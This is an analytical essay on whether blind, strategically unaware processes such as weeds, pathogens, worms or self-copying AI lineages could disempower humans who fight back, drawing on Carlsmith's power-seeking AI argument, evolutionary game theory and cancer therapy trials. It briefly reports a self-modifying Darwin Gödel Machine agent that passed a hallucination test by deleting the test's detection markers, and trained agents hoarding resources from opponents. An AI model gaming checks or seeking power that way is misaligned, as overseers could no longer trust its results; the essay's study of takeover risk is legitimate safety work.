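# Can power-seeking without strategic awareness defeat people who fight back?

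## What is power-seeking without strategic awareness, and what would it mean for it to win?

Something seeks power without strategic awareness when it gains or keeps resources but no part of it models power or aims at it. In this report, such a thing is called a blind process. A virus spreads through a population and makes its hosts' cells produce more virus. Weeds reoccupy fields that farmers keep clearing. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, occupy computers whose owners want the worms gone. No part of a virus, weed or worm represents a contest, though from outside each can look like an enemy that wants ground and defends it.

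People have long fought blind processes such as diseases and crop pests. How far such a process could go has become a pressing question because of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some of the best-known arguments that AI could permanently end human control of the future concern systems that understand their own position and act to improve it. These arguments often rest on the assumption that people would notice and stop systems without this understanding. Whether they would depends on how blind processes fare against adaptive opposition, meaning opponents who observe a threat, model it and change what they do in response.

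### Strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a six-premise argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The premises concern systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power when done at a high level, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

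Two test questions make the last property concrete. What would happen if I had access to more computing power? What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off? A strategically aware system has models that would let it answer about as well as a person could, and it uses those same models when it makes plans. Both halves count. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, plans very well, but its model covers only the board. A language model might be able to write a sound essay on shutdown and still fail the test, because nothing it does draws on that knowledge. (Such a model would not be a blind process either, since part of it does model power. It falls between the two.)

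In a later essay, part of a series on how to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it, Carlsmith breaks these conditions down further and makes strategic awareness one item in a longer list. He uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power in problematic and unintended ways. Before an AI system does this, it must be able to search over plans, the search must drive its behaviour and include a rogue plan, and the system must stick to the plan it picks. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. Going rogue must also look better to it than its best alternative, given the chance and consequences of failing. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on planning and motivation. Weeds gain ground without satisfying any of them.

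### How selection imitates power-seeking

Weeds do this through selection, the change in a population as variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common. Selection has three requirements, none of which involves a goal: members of the population must differ from one another, the differences must affect how many copies each one leaves, and copies must resemble their originals.

Barnyard grass in rice paddies is a good example. The ordinary plant sprawls and has red stems. Asian rice farmers have traditionally weeded by hand, pulling whatever stands out, so plants that happened to be slightly more upright or greener survived more often and left more seed. Over hundreds of generations, this produced an upright, green-stemmed strain that looks like rice. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* describes how biologists there, at Zhejiang University and at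 the Chinese Academy of Sciences sequenced the genomes of the mimics and of ordinary plants. They traced the mimic to the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago, when the region was becoming the economic centre of Song dynasty China and farmers may have begun to weed harder. They also found signs of selection in stretches of the genome containing 87 genes that probably shape the plant's build, including one that controls the angle at which side shoots leave the stem.

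Suppose that one weed in a thousand is a mimic, that each round of weeding misses 40% of the mimics and 20% of the ordinary weeds, and that all survivors seed equally well. The ratio of mimics to ordinary weeds then doubles every generation, and after ten generations mimics make up about half the weeds. If the farmers get better at spotting ordinary weeds and miss only 10% of them, the ratio quadruples every generation, and mimics reach half in five. Getting better at spotting ordinary weeds speeds up the change because the weeding is what selects for mimics.

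The weed's disguise should also be useless where nobody inspects the plants. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the country's main rice region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American rice farmers use machines, so nobody walks the paddies picking out the odd-looking plants.

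Seen from outside, the mimics hold territory, disguise themselves and outlast attempts to remove them, which is close to what people fear from a power-seeking machine. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats this kind of history as a reason for calm about AI. It argues that organisms evolved a drive to acquire as much as possible and shut out rivals because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. That may well be right about desires. But a blind process can produce the same behavior without any desire for domination, and the rice farmers were also selecting for usefulness. They meant to keep only rice, but they judged by eye, so weeds that looked like rice survived.

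Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that selection among AI systems doesn't require any of them to intend to reproduce. Lineages of models multiply when companies deploy them and when developers distil them (train a new model to imitate an older one). They vary through training and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Systems whose behaviour happens to support more copying become more common.

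### Four grades of opponent

Blind processes differ a great deal in what they can do when somebody fights back, so dividing processes into just "blind" and "aware" is misleading.

| Opponent | What changes when people fight back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replicator | Only its numbers; each copy behaves as the first did | A simple computer worm |
| Evolving population | The mix of variants, after some of them have died | Barnyard grass under hand-weeding |
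| Learner or planner with no model of power | The behaviour of the individual system, through training or through planning in a narrow model | AlphaGo |
| Strategically aware agent | Its plans, including plans for countermeasures that nobody has taken yet | A general; the AI systems in Carlsmith's argument |

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, and a fixed replicator passes on no useful variation. A forest fire is loosely similar because it spreads but never gets better at spreading. A thermostat doesn't count as power-seeking because it reacts to its surroundings but gains nothing.

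The learner is the least familiar of the four, and a game of hide-and-seek shows what it can do. Carlsmith describes how OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but did not reward either team for touching the objects. Hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in. Hiders then learned to reach the ramp first and lock it in their own room, although it was of no direct use to them. In another version, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking down every box and ramp.

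The agents took control of resources and denied them to an opponent because doing so happened to affect their reward. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning this involved. Still, their simulated world had no equivalent of an off switch or a supply of computing power, so it is hard to see how they could have passed his two test questions.

Placing a system in the right row can be difficult because a whole may have a property that its parts lack. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with several modules. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. No module is trying to raise earnings, but together they plan strategically to raise them. We therefore have to judge the whole as well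 as its parts, and this applies to an evolving population too, since it is also made of mindless parts.

The weed population is not a planner by Carlsmith's standard, which counts a system as planning if it does something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. We predict what a planner will do from what it expects to happen, but we predict how a weed population will change from what has been killing it. Barnyard grass came to look like rice because weeders had been removing the plants they could tell apart from rice, not because it expected to be weeded.

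### Three grades of success

A process without strategic awareness could "win" in at least three senses, and the evidence for them differs enormously. It persists if it survives attempts to remove it. It does harm if it causes damage on a large scale, and a convenient threshold is the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise, where power-seeking AI systems collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. The process disempowers humanity if it permanently ends human control of the future, which is the outcome in his fifth premise.

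A process does not have to achieve these in order. Barnyard grass has persisted in rice paddies for a thousand years without threatening human control of the world. A pathogen could do terrible harm in two years and then run out of people to infect. Even disempowerment does not strictly require persistence, since a disease that killed everyone and died out with its last host would have permanently ended human control. People win a war by ending up in charge, but a process without strategic awareness can win without being in charge of anything afterwards, so words such as "takeover" overstate what it has to do.

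In another respect, winning is harder than it sounds, because disempowerment has to be permanent and reach nearly all of humanity. A catastrophe that killed half the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not count as disempowerment if the survivors rebuilt and went on deciding their own affairs. The long record of germs and weeds surviving human attack shows that blind processes can persist, which is far short of showing that they can disempower humanity.

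### The containment claim

Carlsmith concentrates on AI systems that seek power because he finds it much less clear how people could fail to notice or control the danger from other systems until it threatened humanity's whole future. He contrasts power-seeking systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but is not trying to spread. He allows that AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but says the harm is more easily limited by the power they already have, and that they will not try to keep that power when people move to stop them.

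He says in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imagined self-copying machines that consume their surroundings) are closer to the AI case than contamination is, but that they also lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence.

Neither of the reasons in Carlsmith's main text applies to a replicator. The power a replicator already has does not cap the harm it can do, because copying adds to that power. A replicator also persists when people try to remove it, as the rice farmers found, even though no plant was trying to. The footnote therefore rests only on the observation that replicators lack agency and intelligence, and Carlsmith does not argue there that this lack is enough to make them containable. It implies that a blind process, however well it copies and adapts, will not permanently disempower people who can respond to it. That claim is worth testing, but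 Carlsmith's own wording is more cautious. He says failure is hard to see, which does not rule it out.

In another footnote, he also suggests that one can argue for power-seeking without any concept of agency. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances. If it enters a new circumstance where gaining power would promote that outcome, and its behaviour generalises, one should expect it to gain power. He thinks the argument is stronger with planning included, and weaker if developers trained the system to produce the outcome without visible power-seeking. Even so, the argument describes fairly well how a learner with no model of power might become dangerous.

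For the containment claim to fail, people would have to keep failing to notice, contain or correct the process until it was too late. They could easily miss it at first, since a process under inspection tends to evolve toward whatever the inspectors miss. They would be less likely to keep missing it if it did enormous harm, because the harm would reveal it. For people not to notice in time, the damage would have to come nearly all at once, or they would have to misread its cause for a long time.

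Containment would fail if the process grew to a decisive size within people's reaction time, the time from the start of a threat until a countermeasure takes effect. It would also fail if the process kept adapting to new countermeasures faster than people could devise them. This second route is harder than the rice mimic suggests, because the mimic beat only one method, hand-weeding, which farmers repeated for centuries. To disempower humanity, a process would have to beat whatever people tried next, including changes as large as the switch from weeding by hand to weeding by machine.

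Correction could also fail because people stop making the effort. In Lo and Zhao's model, some AI instances spend part of their resources helping humans, and others spend everything on copying themselves. Failures occasionally strike whole lineages, and humans help restore them. If humans take care to restore the helpful ones first, selection can favour helpfulness. But checking which ones are helpful takes effort, while the benefits of helpful AI may go to everyone, so selection among humans favours those who leave the checking to others. Helpfulness then declines, and in some versions the human population falls to zero. No AI system in the model reasons about human welfare or plans against it. However, the model assumes that self-directed AI harms people, so it cannot be evidence that real systems would.

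In the same model, AI lineages that cannot recover from failures without human help decline as the human population shrinks, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions they never drive human numbers to zero. To disempower humanity, power-seeking without strategic awareness must therefore either be able to do without the people it displaces or succeed before its dependence on them causes its own decline.

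The process must also lack strategic awareness throughout. Carlsmith expects AI systems to become strategically aware largely because awareness is useful. A process that became aware partway to victory would be an example of his original worry, and would not refute the claim that power-seeking without strategic awareness can be contained.

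## Why should an opponent who can think ahead have the advantage?

The containment claim assumes that foresight gives a large advantage over an opponent that has none. Stackelberg evolutionary game theory, which combines economics and population biology, offers a way to check how large that advantage is and where it comes from. The theory is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who studied markets in which one strong firm moves first and weaker firms react.

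### Leaders and followers

In the evolutionary version, the leader can reason and the follower is a population under selection. A doctor leads and tumour cells follow, or a fishery manager leads and fish follow. Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, write the leader's action as *m* (a drug dose or a rate of fishing, for example), the size of the population as *x*, and its typical trait as *u* (such as drug resistance or body size). Two equations describe the followers:

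*dx/dt = x · G(v, u, x, m)*, at *v = u*

*du/dt = σ · ∂G/∂v*, at *v = u*

*G* is the growth rate per head of individuals with trait *v* living among others with trait *u*. Under the equation for *x*, the population grows when its typical member more than replaces itself. Under the equation for *u*, the trait moves in whichever direction would let a slightly different individual grow in number faster. It moves more quickly when that advantage is larger and when *σ*, the speed of evolution, is higher.

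The equations include only the present value of *m* because the followers can't look ahead. A drug that the doctor plans to introduce next month affects neither equation until then. An opponent with strategic awareness could start preparing for it today, but tumour cells can be ready for it only by luck, if a defence that evolved against the current drug also works against the next one.

The leader wants to maximise some objective *Q*, which may depend on the action, the trait and the population size. Stein and colleagues distinguish three ways of going about this:

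- A naive leader applies constant maximum pressure and ignores how the population will respond.
- An ecologically enlightened leader works out how the action will change the population's size, but treats its trait as fixed. As the trait changes, this leader adjusts. The two sides settle at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither can do better by changing course alone.
- An evolutionarily enlightened leader works out in advance which trait will evolve under each possible action and picks the action with the best final result. This is the Stackelberg strategy.

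Once everything has settled, the third leader can never do worse than the second, since the Nash action is always among the options.

*Fisheries management as a Stackelberg Evolutionary Game* (Salvioli, Dubbeldam and colleagues, 2021) models fish that evolve to mature at a size equal to their growth rate divided by their total death rate. With a growth rate of 5 and a natural death rate of 0.2, that size is 25. If fishing adds 0.3 to the death rate, it falls to 10. A manager who takes the size of the fish as given harvests heavily and ends up with small fish, while one who expects the shrinkage harvests less and earns more. A similar change has happened at sea, where the average age at which North East Arctic cod mature fell from 10 or 11 years in the 1930s to about 7 by the 1990s.

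### Attacking a tumour at full strength

Cancer treatment is closer to the question here because the leader, the physician, wants to eliminate the followers, the cancer cells. Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment*, model a tumour made up of sensitive cells, which never evolve resistance, and cells that can evolve resistance but grow more slowly as they do. The figures below are illustrative calculations from that model's equations and parameter values, not data from actual patients.

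Cells grow at a rate of at most 0.45 and die naturally at a rate of 0.01. The full dose of the drug, defined as 1, adds 0.50 to the death rate of a cell with no resistance. If the cells could not evolve, any constant dose above 0.88 would therefore eliminate the tumour.

But the cells do evolve, and under the full dose their resistance settles at a level where the drug adds only 0.09 to the death rate. Resistance also lowers their maximum growth rate to 0.21, less than half the original, but that is still about twice their new death rate. The tumour settles at 54% of the largest size the body could support, and every cell in it is resistant.

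Salvioli and colleagues compare treatments using a score for the patient's quality of life. The score starts at 1 and falls with the size of the tumour (half the weight), the level of resistance (a quarter) and the dose (a quarter).

| Strategy | Dose | Resistance | Tumour, % of maximum size | Sensitive cells, % of maximum size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant maximum dose | 1.00 | 0.92 | 54 | 0 | 0.39 |
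| Ecologically enlightened (Nash) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 67 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Evolutionarily enlightened (Stackelberg) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 70 | 17 | 0.46 |

Constant maximum attack comes last, as Stein and colleagues say it often does. It leaves the smallest tumour, but the score also includes resistance and the drug's side effects. That scoring makes sense for a doctor who has to manage a disease for years. People facing a process that might kill everyone would care far more about its size, and if only size mattered, the maximum dose would be the best constant dose in this example. The advice to hold back is therefore strongest where the leader expects to live with the opponent for a long time.

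Most of the gain also comes from giving up the maximum dose. Foreseeing how resistance will evolve, rather than adjusting to it as it appears, adds less than 0.01 to the score.

The calculation is also limited because it covers only where the tumour ends up. A shrinking tumour may lose its last cell before resistance has evolved, in which case the full dose cures the patient. Some doctors try to bring this about. Salvioli and colleagues describe trials in which a "first strike" cuts the tumour below a critical size and "second strike" treatments then aim to finish it off. So a doctor who thinks ahead may sometimes treat aggressively instead of holding back, while keeping a second treatment in reserve so that the tumour cannot adapt to it.

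### The prostate cancer trial

Doctors at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida have tested the restrained approach on men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone suppression alone. The standard treatment is a daily dose of the drug abiraterone until the cancer progresses. According to Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, daily dosing kills the sensitive cells, which removes the competition that had been holding back the resistant ones. Biologists call this competitive release.

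Their alternative, adaptive therapy, deliberately keeps drug-sensitive cells alive. The doctors tracked PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly indicates how much cancer there is. They stopped the drug once PSA had fallen to less than half its original level and restarted it when PSA returned to that original level. During each break, the sensitive cells could outgrow the resistant ones, because resistance is a disadvantage without the drug. The drug would then work again when they restarted it.

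Zhang and colleagues compared 17 men who had adaptive therapy with 16 men at the same centre in the same period who met the entry requirements but had chosen standard dosing.

| | Adaptive dosing (17 men) | Standard dosing (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still without progression at the time of the report | 4 | 0 |

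On average, the men on adaptive therapy were off the drug for 46% of their time in the trial. Their cancers still escaped control in most cases, since 13 of the 17 men had left the trial's cycles by the time of the report. Even the far-sighted leader mostly delayed that outcome.

The gap between the groups is large, but the men were not randomly assigned to treatments. Men who choose an experimental schedule may differ from men who don't in ways that a retrospective comparison can miss. In *Response to Mistry*, a reply to a critic, the researchers acknowledged that the comparison group was not a randomised control, but argued that the two groups were well matched on tumour grade, initial PSA and the location of the cancer's spread. The comparison group also did not do unusually badly. The first report on the trial, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant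 prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), put the usual time to progression under standard dosing at about 16.5 months.

A randomised trial called ANZadapt should give a better answer. Its planned size is 168 people, according to Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt* page, and ANZUP, the cancer-trials group that runs it, lists it as in follow-up.

Adaptive therapy also depends on features of cancer that other opponents may lack. Resistance must put cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, which *Adaptive cancer therapy*, a review, treats as the basic hypothesis of the method. The cells must also crowd one another enough for sensitive ones to hold back resistant ones. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy*, a study of lung cancer in mice, finds that the therapy is limited by how strongly crowding slows growth and how readily the cells produce new heritable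 variants.

### Extorting an opponent that only adapts

The tumour models show what a leader can do by anticipating evolution. A result about a much simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, suggests that a player who understands the game can go further and turn the other side's adaptation to their own advantage. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds.

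Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix a relationship between the two long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. For example, a player can ensure that her average exceeds 1 point by three times as much as his does. To do this, she cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only he did, and 0 if neither did.

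The proof uses a determinant, a single number computed from a square table of numbers. Press and Dyson showed that any weighted sum of the two average scores, plus a constant, is proportional to a determinant. One column of its table depends only on her rules, and another contains the weighted payoffs. If she picks rules that make these two columns identical, the determinant is zero, so the weighted sum plus the constant is zero however he plays. They called such rules "zero-determinant" strategies.

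Suppose he keeps adjusting his play to raise his own score, without considering her strategy. If he always defects, both end up with 1. The more he cooperates, the more he gets, so he ends up always cooperating. He then averages about 1.91 points per round and she averages about 3.73, compared with 3 each if both had always cooperated. A longer memory would not help him. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against a player with an extortion factor of 5. All ten ended up at the point where the extortioner got the maximum of 3.94 and the learner got 1.59.

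A player who realises what is going on has an option that adaptation alone does not give him. He can refuse to cooperate, even though this lowers his own payoff, until the other player offers a better split. The contest then becomes a bargaining problem in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it.

She can also use a related strategy to set his score at any level between 1 and 3. She could change the level slowly to reward him for whatever behaviour she likes, and he would evolve towards it. Breeders and laboratory scientists do much the same with real organisms.

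### Replies to Press and Dyson

Several biologists doubted that the result had much to do with evolution. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, pioneers of evolutionary game theory, pointed out in an online exchange that evolution happens to populations, while Press and Dyson's learner is an individual who adapts (Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, 2012). In a population, a successful strategy spreads and so increasingly meets copies of itself. When two extortioners each insist on a larger share of the gains, they end up with none.

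Later work supported this. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that extortion can last in very small populations, where beating your direct opponent matters a lot. In large populations it is temporary, but it helps the population move from constant defection to cooperation.

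These results weaken the idea that extortion will take over a single population. They apply much less to a contest between two different populations, such as people and a pathogen, where success does not lead the extortioners to play against one another. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), the prospects of extortion improve significantly there, and a host species could use it to enslave the organisms that live inside it. The host would not need to understand the strategy, which consists of four numbers that selection could in principle produce. Press and Dyson's own first examples came from a mindless search. Press recalled in the online exchange that his program kept crashing at points that turned out to lie on a single plane.

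An extortioner can also meet a player who won't adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles, so that the extortioner adapts and the other player follows a fixed rule. They identified "unbending" strategies against which the extortioner earns less the more she demands. One example is a generous player who always falls short of 3 points by twice as much as she does. By Chen and Fu's formula, an extortioner who demands three times his gain averages 2.2 points against this player, who gets 1.4. If she lowers the demand towards an equal split, both scores approach 3, so an extortioner who cares about her own score ends up offering a fair deal.

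Laboratory results are mixed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired people with computer players and found, as their title states, that *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which computer extortioners outscored people, but people cooperated much less with them. They also note that people who resist extortion may eventually give up, for example when they know they are facing a preprogrammed computer. This is reasonable, because a program that cannot learn will not improve its offer. An opponent with no understanding can therefore be harder to resist than one with some.

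### An opponent that does not respond at all

A fixed replicator, such as a simple worm, never changes its behaviour, so a leader gains no advantage from anticipating how it will adapt. Stein and colleagues prove that if the leader's action has no effect on the follower's trait, the Nash and Stackelberg strategies are the same. The far-sighted leader's Stackelberg calculation differs from the Nash calculation by a single term, which is multiplied by the rate at which the trait changes with the action. When that rate is zero, the term disappears, and the leader can anticipate only the population's size.

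The leader can still have the advantage. In the tumour example, the cells that couldn't evolve died under any dose above 0.88. People facing an unresponsive process don't have to anticipate its reactions. They can try one measure after another and keep whatever works, because it will go on working. But foresight about evolution won't help them if they have no measure strong enough or can't apply it in time.

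Some opponents respond only when pressure exceeds a certain level, so the leader's best plan is to go no higher. In another of Stein and colleagues' fishing models, the fish keep the same trait until fishing effort exceeds 0.45, when the population splits into two types that are both harder to catch. If the profitable level of effort is above that threshold, the far-sighted manager fishes at exactly 0.45.

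The prisoner's dilemma is less reassuring, because a player who never adjusts can set the terms for one who keeps trying to improve its position. Press and Dyson say their extortioner can fix her rules and then stop paying attention. If she does, the other player gains nothing by holding out. Chen and Fu's unbending player is also fixed, and an extortioner who adjusts to improve her own position has to give way to it. People cannot deter, bargain with or wear down an opponent that does not respond to them.

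But in the prisoner's dilemma, neither party can remove the other, and each depends on the other for points. Owners who can wipe an infected computer have no reason to care whether a worm would bargain, unlike a host that cannot kill its parasite without killing itself. Being unable to respond is mostly a weakness where people can remove the process, but it can be a strength where they need it or can't get rid of it.

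### What the leader's advantage depends on

The models give the leader several things that people in a real contest may not have, including a good model of the opponent. Stein and colleagues point out that managers often don't know how fast a population will evolve, or even which trait will change. Cancer cells may have several routes to resistance, and different patients' tumours may take different ones. They suggest starting with an ecologically enlightened approach to see how quickly and in which direction the population evolves. The prostate trial offers some evidence that a rough model can be good enough. Its data implied that the sensitive cells' competitive edge over the resistant ones was two to three times greater than the researchers had assumed, yet patients still appear to have benefited.

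The leader also needs to see what is happening. The men in the trial had blood tests every four to six weeks and scans every twelve. PSA shows roughly how much cancer there is, but not how much of it is resistant. Stein and colleagues say the technology for tracking the mix of traits in a varied population is still inadequate. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, see an opportunity in tests for tumour DNA circulating in the blood. These patients at least knew they were ill, but a process that nobody has noticed has no leader opposing it.

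Information is no use if action comes too late. In the tumour example, the best dose leaves the tumour right at the 70% mark, where the model counts the disease as progressing. Salvioli and colleagues acknowledge that a small error would push it past that mark, but reply that the doctor could then raise the dose a little. That works only if the doctor notices and acts faster than the tumour grows. Timing may also explain why earlier trials of on-and-off hormone treatment failed to beat continuous treatment. In one, patients first had eight months of continuous treatment, which in Zhang and colleagues' simulations nearly wiped out the sensitive cells that the method needs. Another used fixed eight-month intervals, which were too long in the simulations. In the mathematics, the leader also always survives to make the next move. A patient may not, and a society may not either if the process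 it faces grows large enough before the first countermeasure.

Finally, the models have one leader with one objective. In the fishing model, restraint produces larger fish, and anyone who then fishes harder can temporarily make a higher profit. Salvioli and colleagues call this an invitation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more but all lose once the fish shrink again.

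## How fast can a blind process adapt?

Planning ahead helps little against an opponent that changes faster than the planner can act. How fast a population changes under selection depends on how long a better variant takes to spread and whether one appears before the population dies out.

### Selection, learning and directed search

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares how quickly selection, learning and deliberate search respond to the same change. The model has two actions and two kinds of conditions. For example, a plant's seeds can sprout early or late, and each year either only the early seeds or only the late ones leave offspring. Each lineage passes on a probability *f* of sprouting early, and *p* is the probability that a year favours early seeds.

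A lineage that always sprouted early would die out in the first bad year. Long-run growth is fastest when *f* equals *p*. Lo and Zhao use the term growth regret for the growth a lineage loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, when its *f* is wrong:

*regret = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f))*

For small errors, regret rises with the square of the error, so cutting regret to one percent of its initial value means closing about nine tenths of the gap between *f* and *p*.

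In the main simulation, *p* jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there. One individual in ten thousand already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population's regret falls to one percent of its starting value.

Under Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only because the adapted lineage outgrows the other. In a good year, the ratio of adapted to unadapted plants rises by a factor of 1.5, and in a bad year it falls by the same factor. If 60% of years are good, good years outnumber bad ones by an average of one in every five. The adapted lineage needs a surplus of 29 good years to reach the target, which takes about 145 generations on average. Roughly 115 of those pass before it makes up half the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty, and it grows without limit as the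 lineage's starting share shrinks. A lineage that started at one in a billion would need about 285 generations to reach the target. If no plant had the new behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

In Lamarckian evolution, organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Here the unadapted lineage closes a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation by learning, and its offspring inherit the improvement. Adaptation takes about 22 generations, and a rare adapted lineage makes little difference because the others are improving too.

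Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. In each generation, the agent produces one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best, which then learns as before. Adapting takes about 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 3.9 with ten, and about 3.7 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty helps little because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

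In the long run, this ranking holds if *λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)*, where *λ* is the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and *Δ* is the regret of the old behaviour under the new conditions. In the simulation, *Δ* is 0.081, so learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation, and 10% is just enough. At 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Weak learning slows adaptation because it makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them.

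The condition also shows when selection is fast. If *p* jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, learning would have to close 83% of the gap per generation to beat selection in the long run, and selection alone would reach the target in seven or eight generations. Selection is slow when badly adapted individuals leave almost as many offspring as the others, and fast when most of them leave none, as in a pest population under effective attack.

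None of the three mechanisms requires strategic awareness. The directed agent doesn't know what the best behaviour is, and nothing in it represents power. It needs only variants and a way to tell which are better. A blind process could therefore adapt by directed search, as an AI agent that rewrites its own code might. But the model favours learners, because it assumes every attempt at improvement goes in the right direction. Real searchers sometimes make things worse and have to discard those attempts.

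### From generations to days

The number of generations is a poor guide to who adapts first, because generations differ so much in length. At 30 minutes each, 145 generations take about three days, while a directed learner that completes one cycle a month needs about six months for 6.2 cycles. On these figures, the blind process adapts first if its generations are shorter than about one twenty-third of the learner's cycle, or about 31 hours for a monthly learner.

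A thirty-minute doubling time is a laboratory figure, and bacteria probably double more slowly in the wild. *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many generations bacteria go through per year by dividing the number of mutations they accumulate per year outdoors or in their hosts by the number per generation in the laboratory. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in the laboratory, but by this estimate doubles only about every 15 hours in the wild. The estimated median across bacteria is about 7 hours.

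| Process | Length of one generation or cycle | Time to cut regret to one percent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, fast laboratory bacterium | 30 minutes | 3 days |
| Selection, median wild bacterium | 7 hours | 6 weeks |
| Selection, wild *E. coli* | 15 hours | 3 months |
| Selection, annual weed | 1 year | 145 years |
| Directed learner | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Directed learner | 1 month | 6 months |

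So a median wild bacterium only ties with people who can complete a cycle of testing and improvement every week. Some directed searches are much faster than that. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's system of roughly 10,000 AI agents, which, according to OpenAI, took about 88 hours to propose a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion.

This conversion is only an illustration, because each population in the model adapts alone to conditions that change once and then stay fixed. In a contest, each side's move changes the conditions for the other, so adapting first gives an advantage only until the next move. A Stackelberg leader might prepare before the change. The factor of 23 also depends heavily on the settings. It doubles if the adapted lineage starts at one in a billion, and falls to nearly one if the change is as severe as the jump from 0.1 to 0.9.

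### Searching for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that is mistaken about the best behaviour. The search works as well as before, but it moves toward the evaluator's target instead of the true one. If the evaluator aims at 0.5 when the best value is 0.6, the agent's scores keep improving until it settles at 0.5, where about a quarter of the original regret remains permanently. Producing more variants gets the agent to 0.5 sooner but doesn't reduce the remaining regret.

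In one real case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have used tools that it hasn't. It did this by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

Selection doesn't share this weakness because it has no evaluator. The lineage with the right behaviour leaves more offspring whatever anyone measures, so in the model the population eventually recovers. But recovery is slow when the error is small. With a target of 0.5, the adapted lineage's advantage is about 2% per generation, and if it starts as one in ten thousand of the population, it needs roughly 450 generations to reach half.

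This favours a blind process when its opponents rely on a measure that no longer reflects what matters and when they see the real results late or not at all. Rice farmers who weeded by eye were in that position. A drug-resistant germ doesn't need such a measure, because it survives if the drug fails to kill it.

The advantage shrinks if people check real outcomes. A farmer who counts weed seeds in the harvest can correct the target within a season, while selection in the example above, at one generation a year, would need centuries. A blind process can also go wrong in the same way as its opponents if it searches under an evaluator, as the self-modifying agents do.

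### Whether a resistant variant turns up

In Lo and Zhao's model, some individuals already have the right behaviour and the population is never in danger of dying out. Neither is guaranteed when people are trying to eliminate a population. To survive, a shrinking population has to produce a resistant variant, and that variant has to spread, before the last individual dies. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue.

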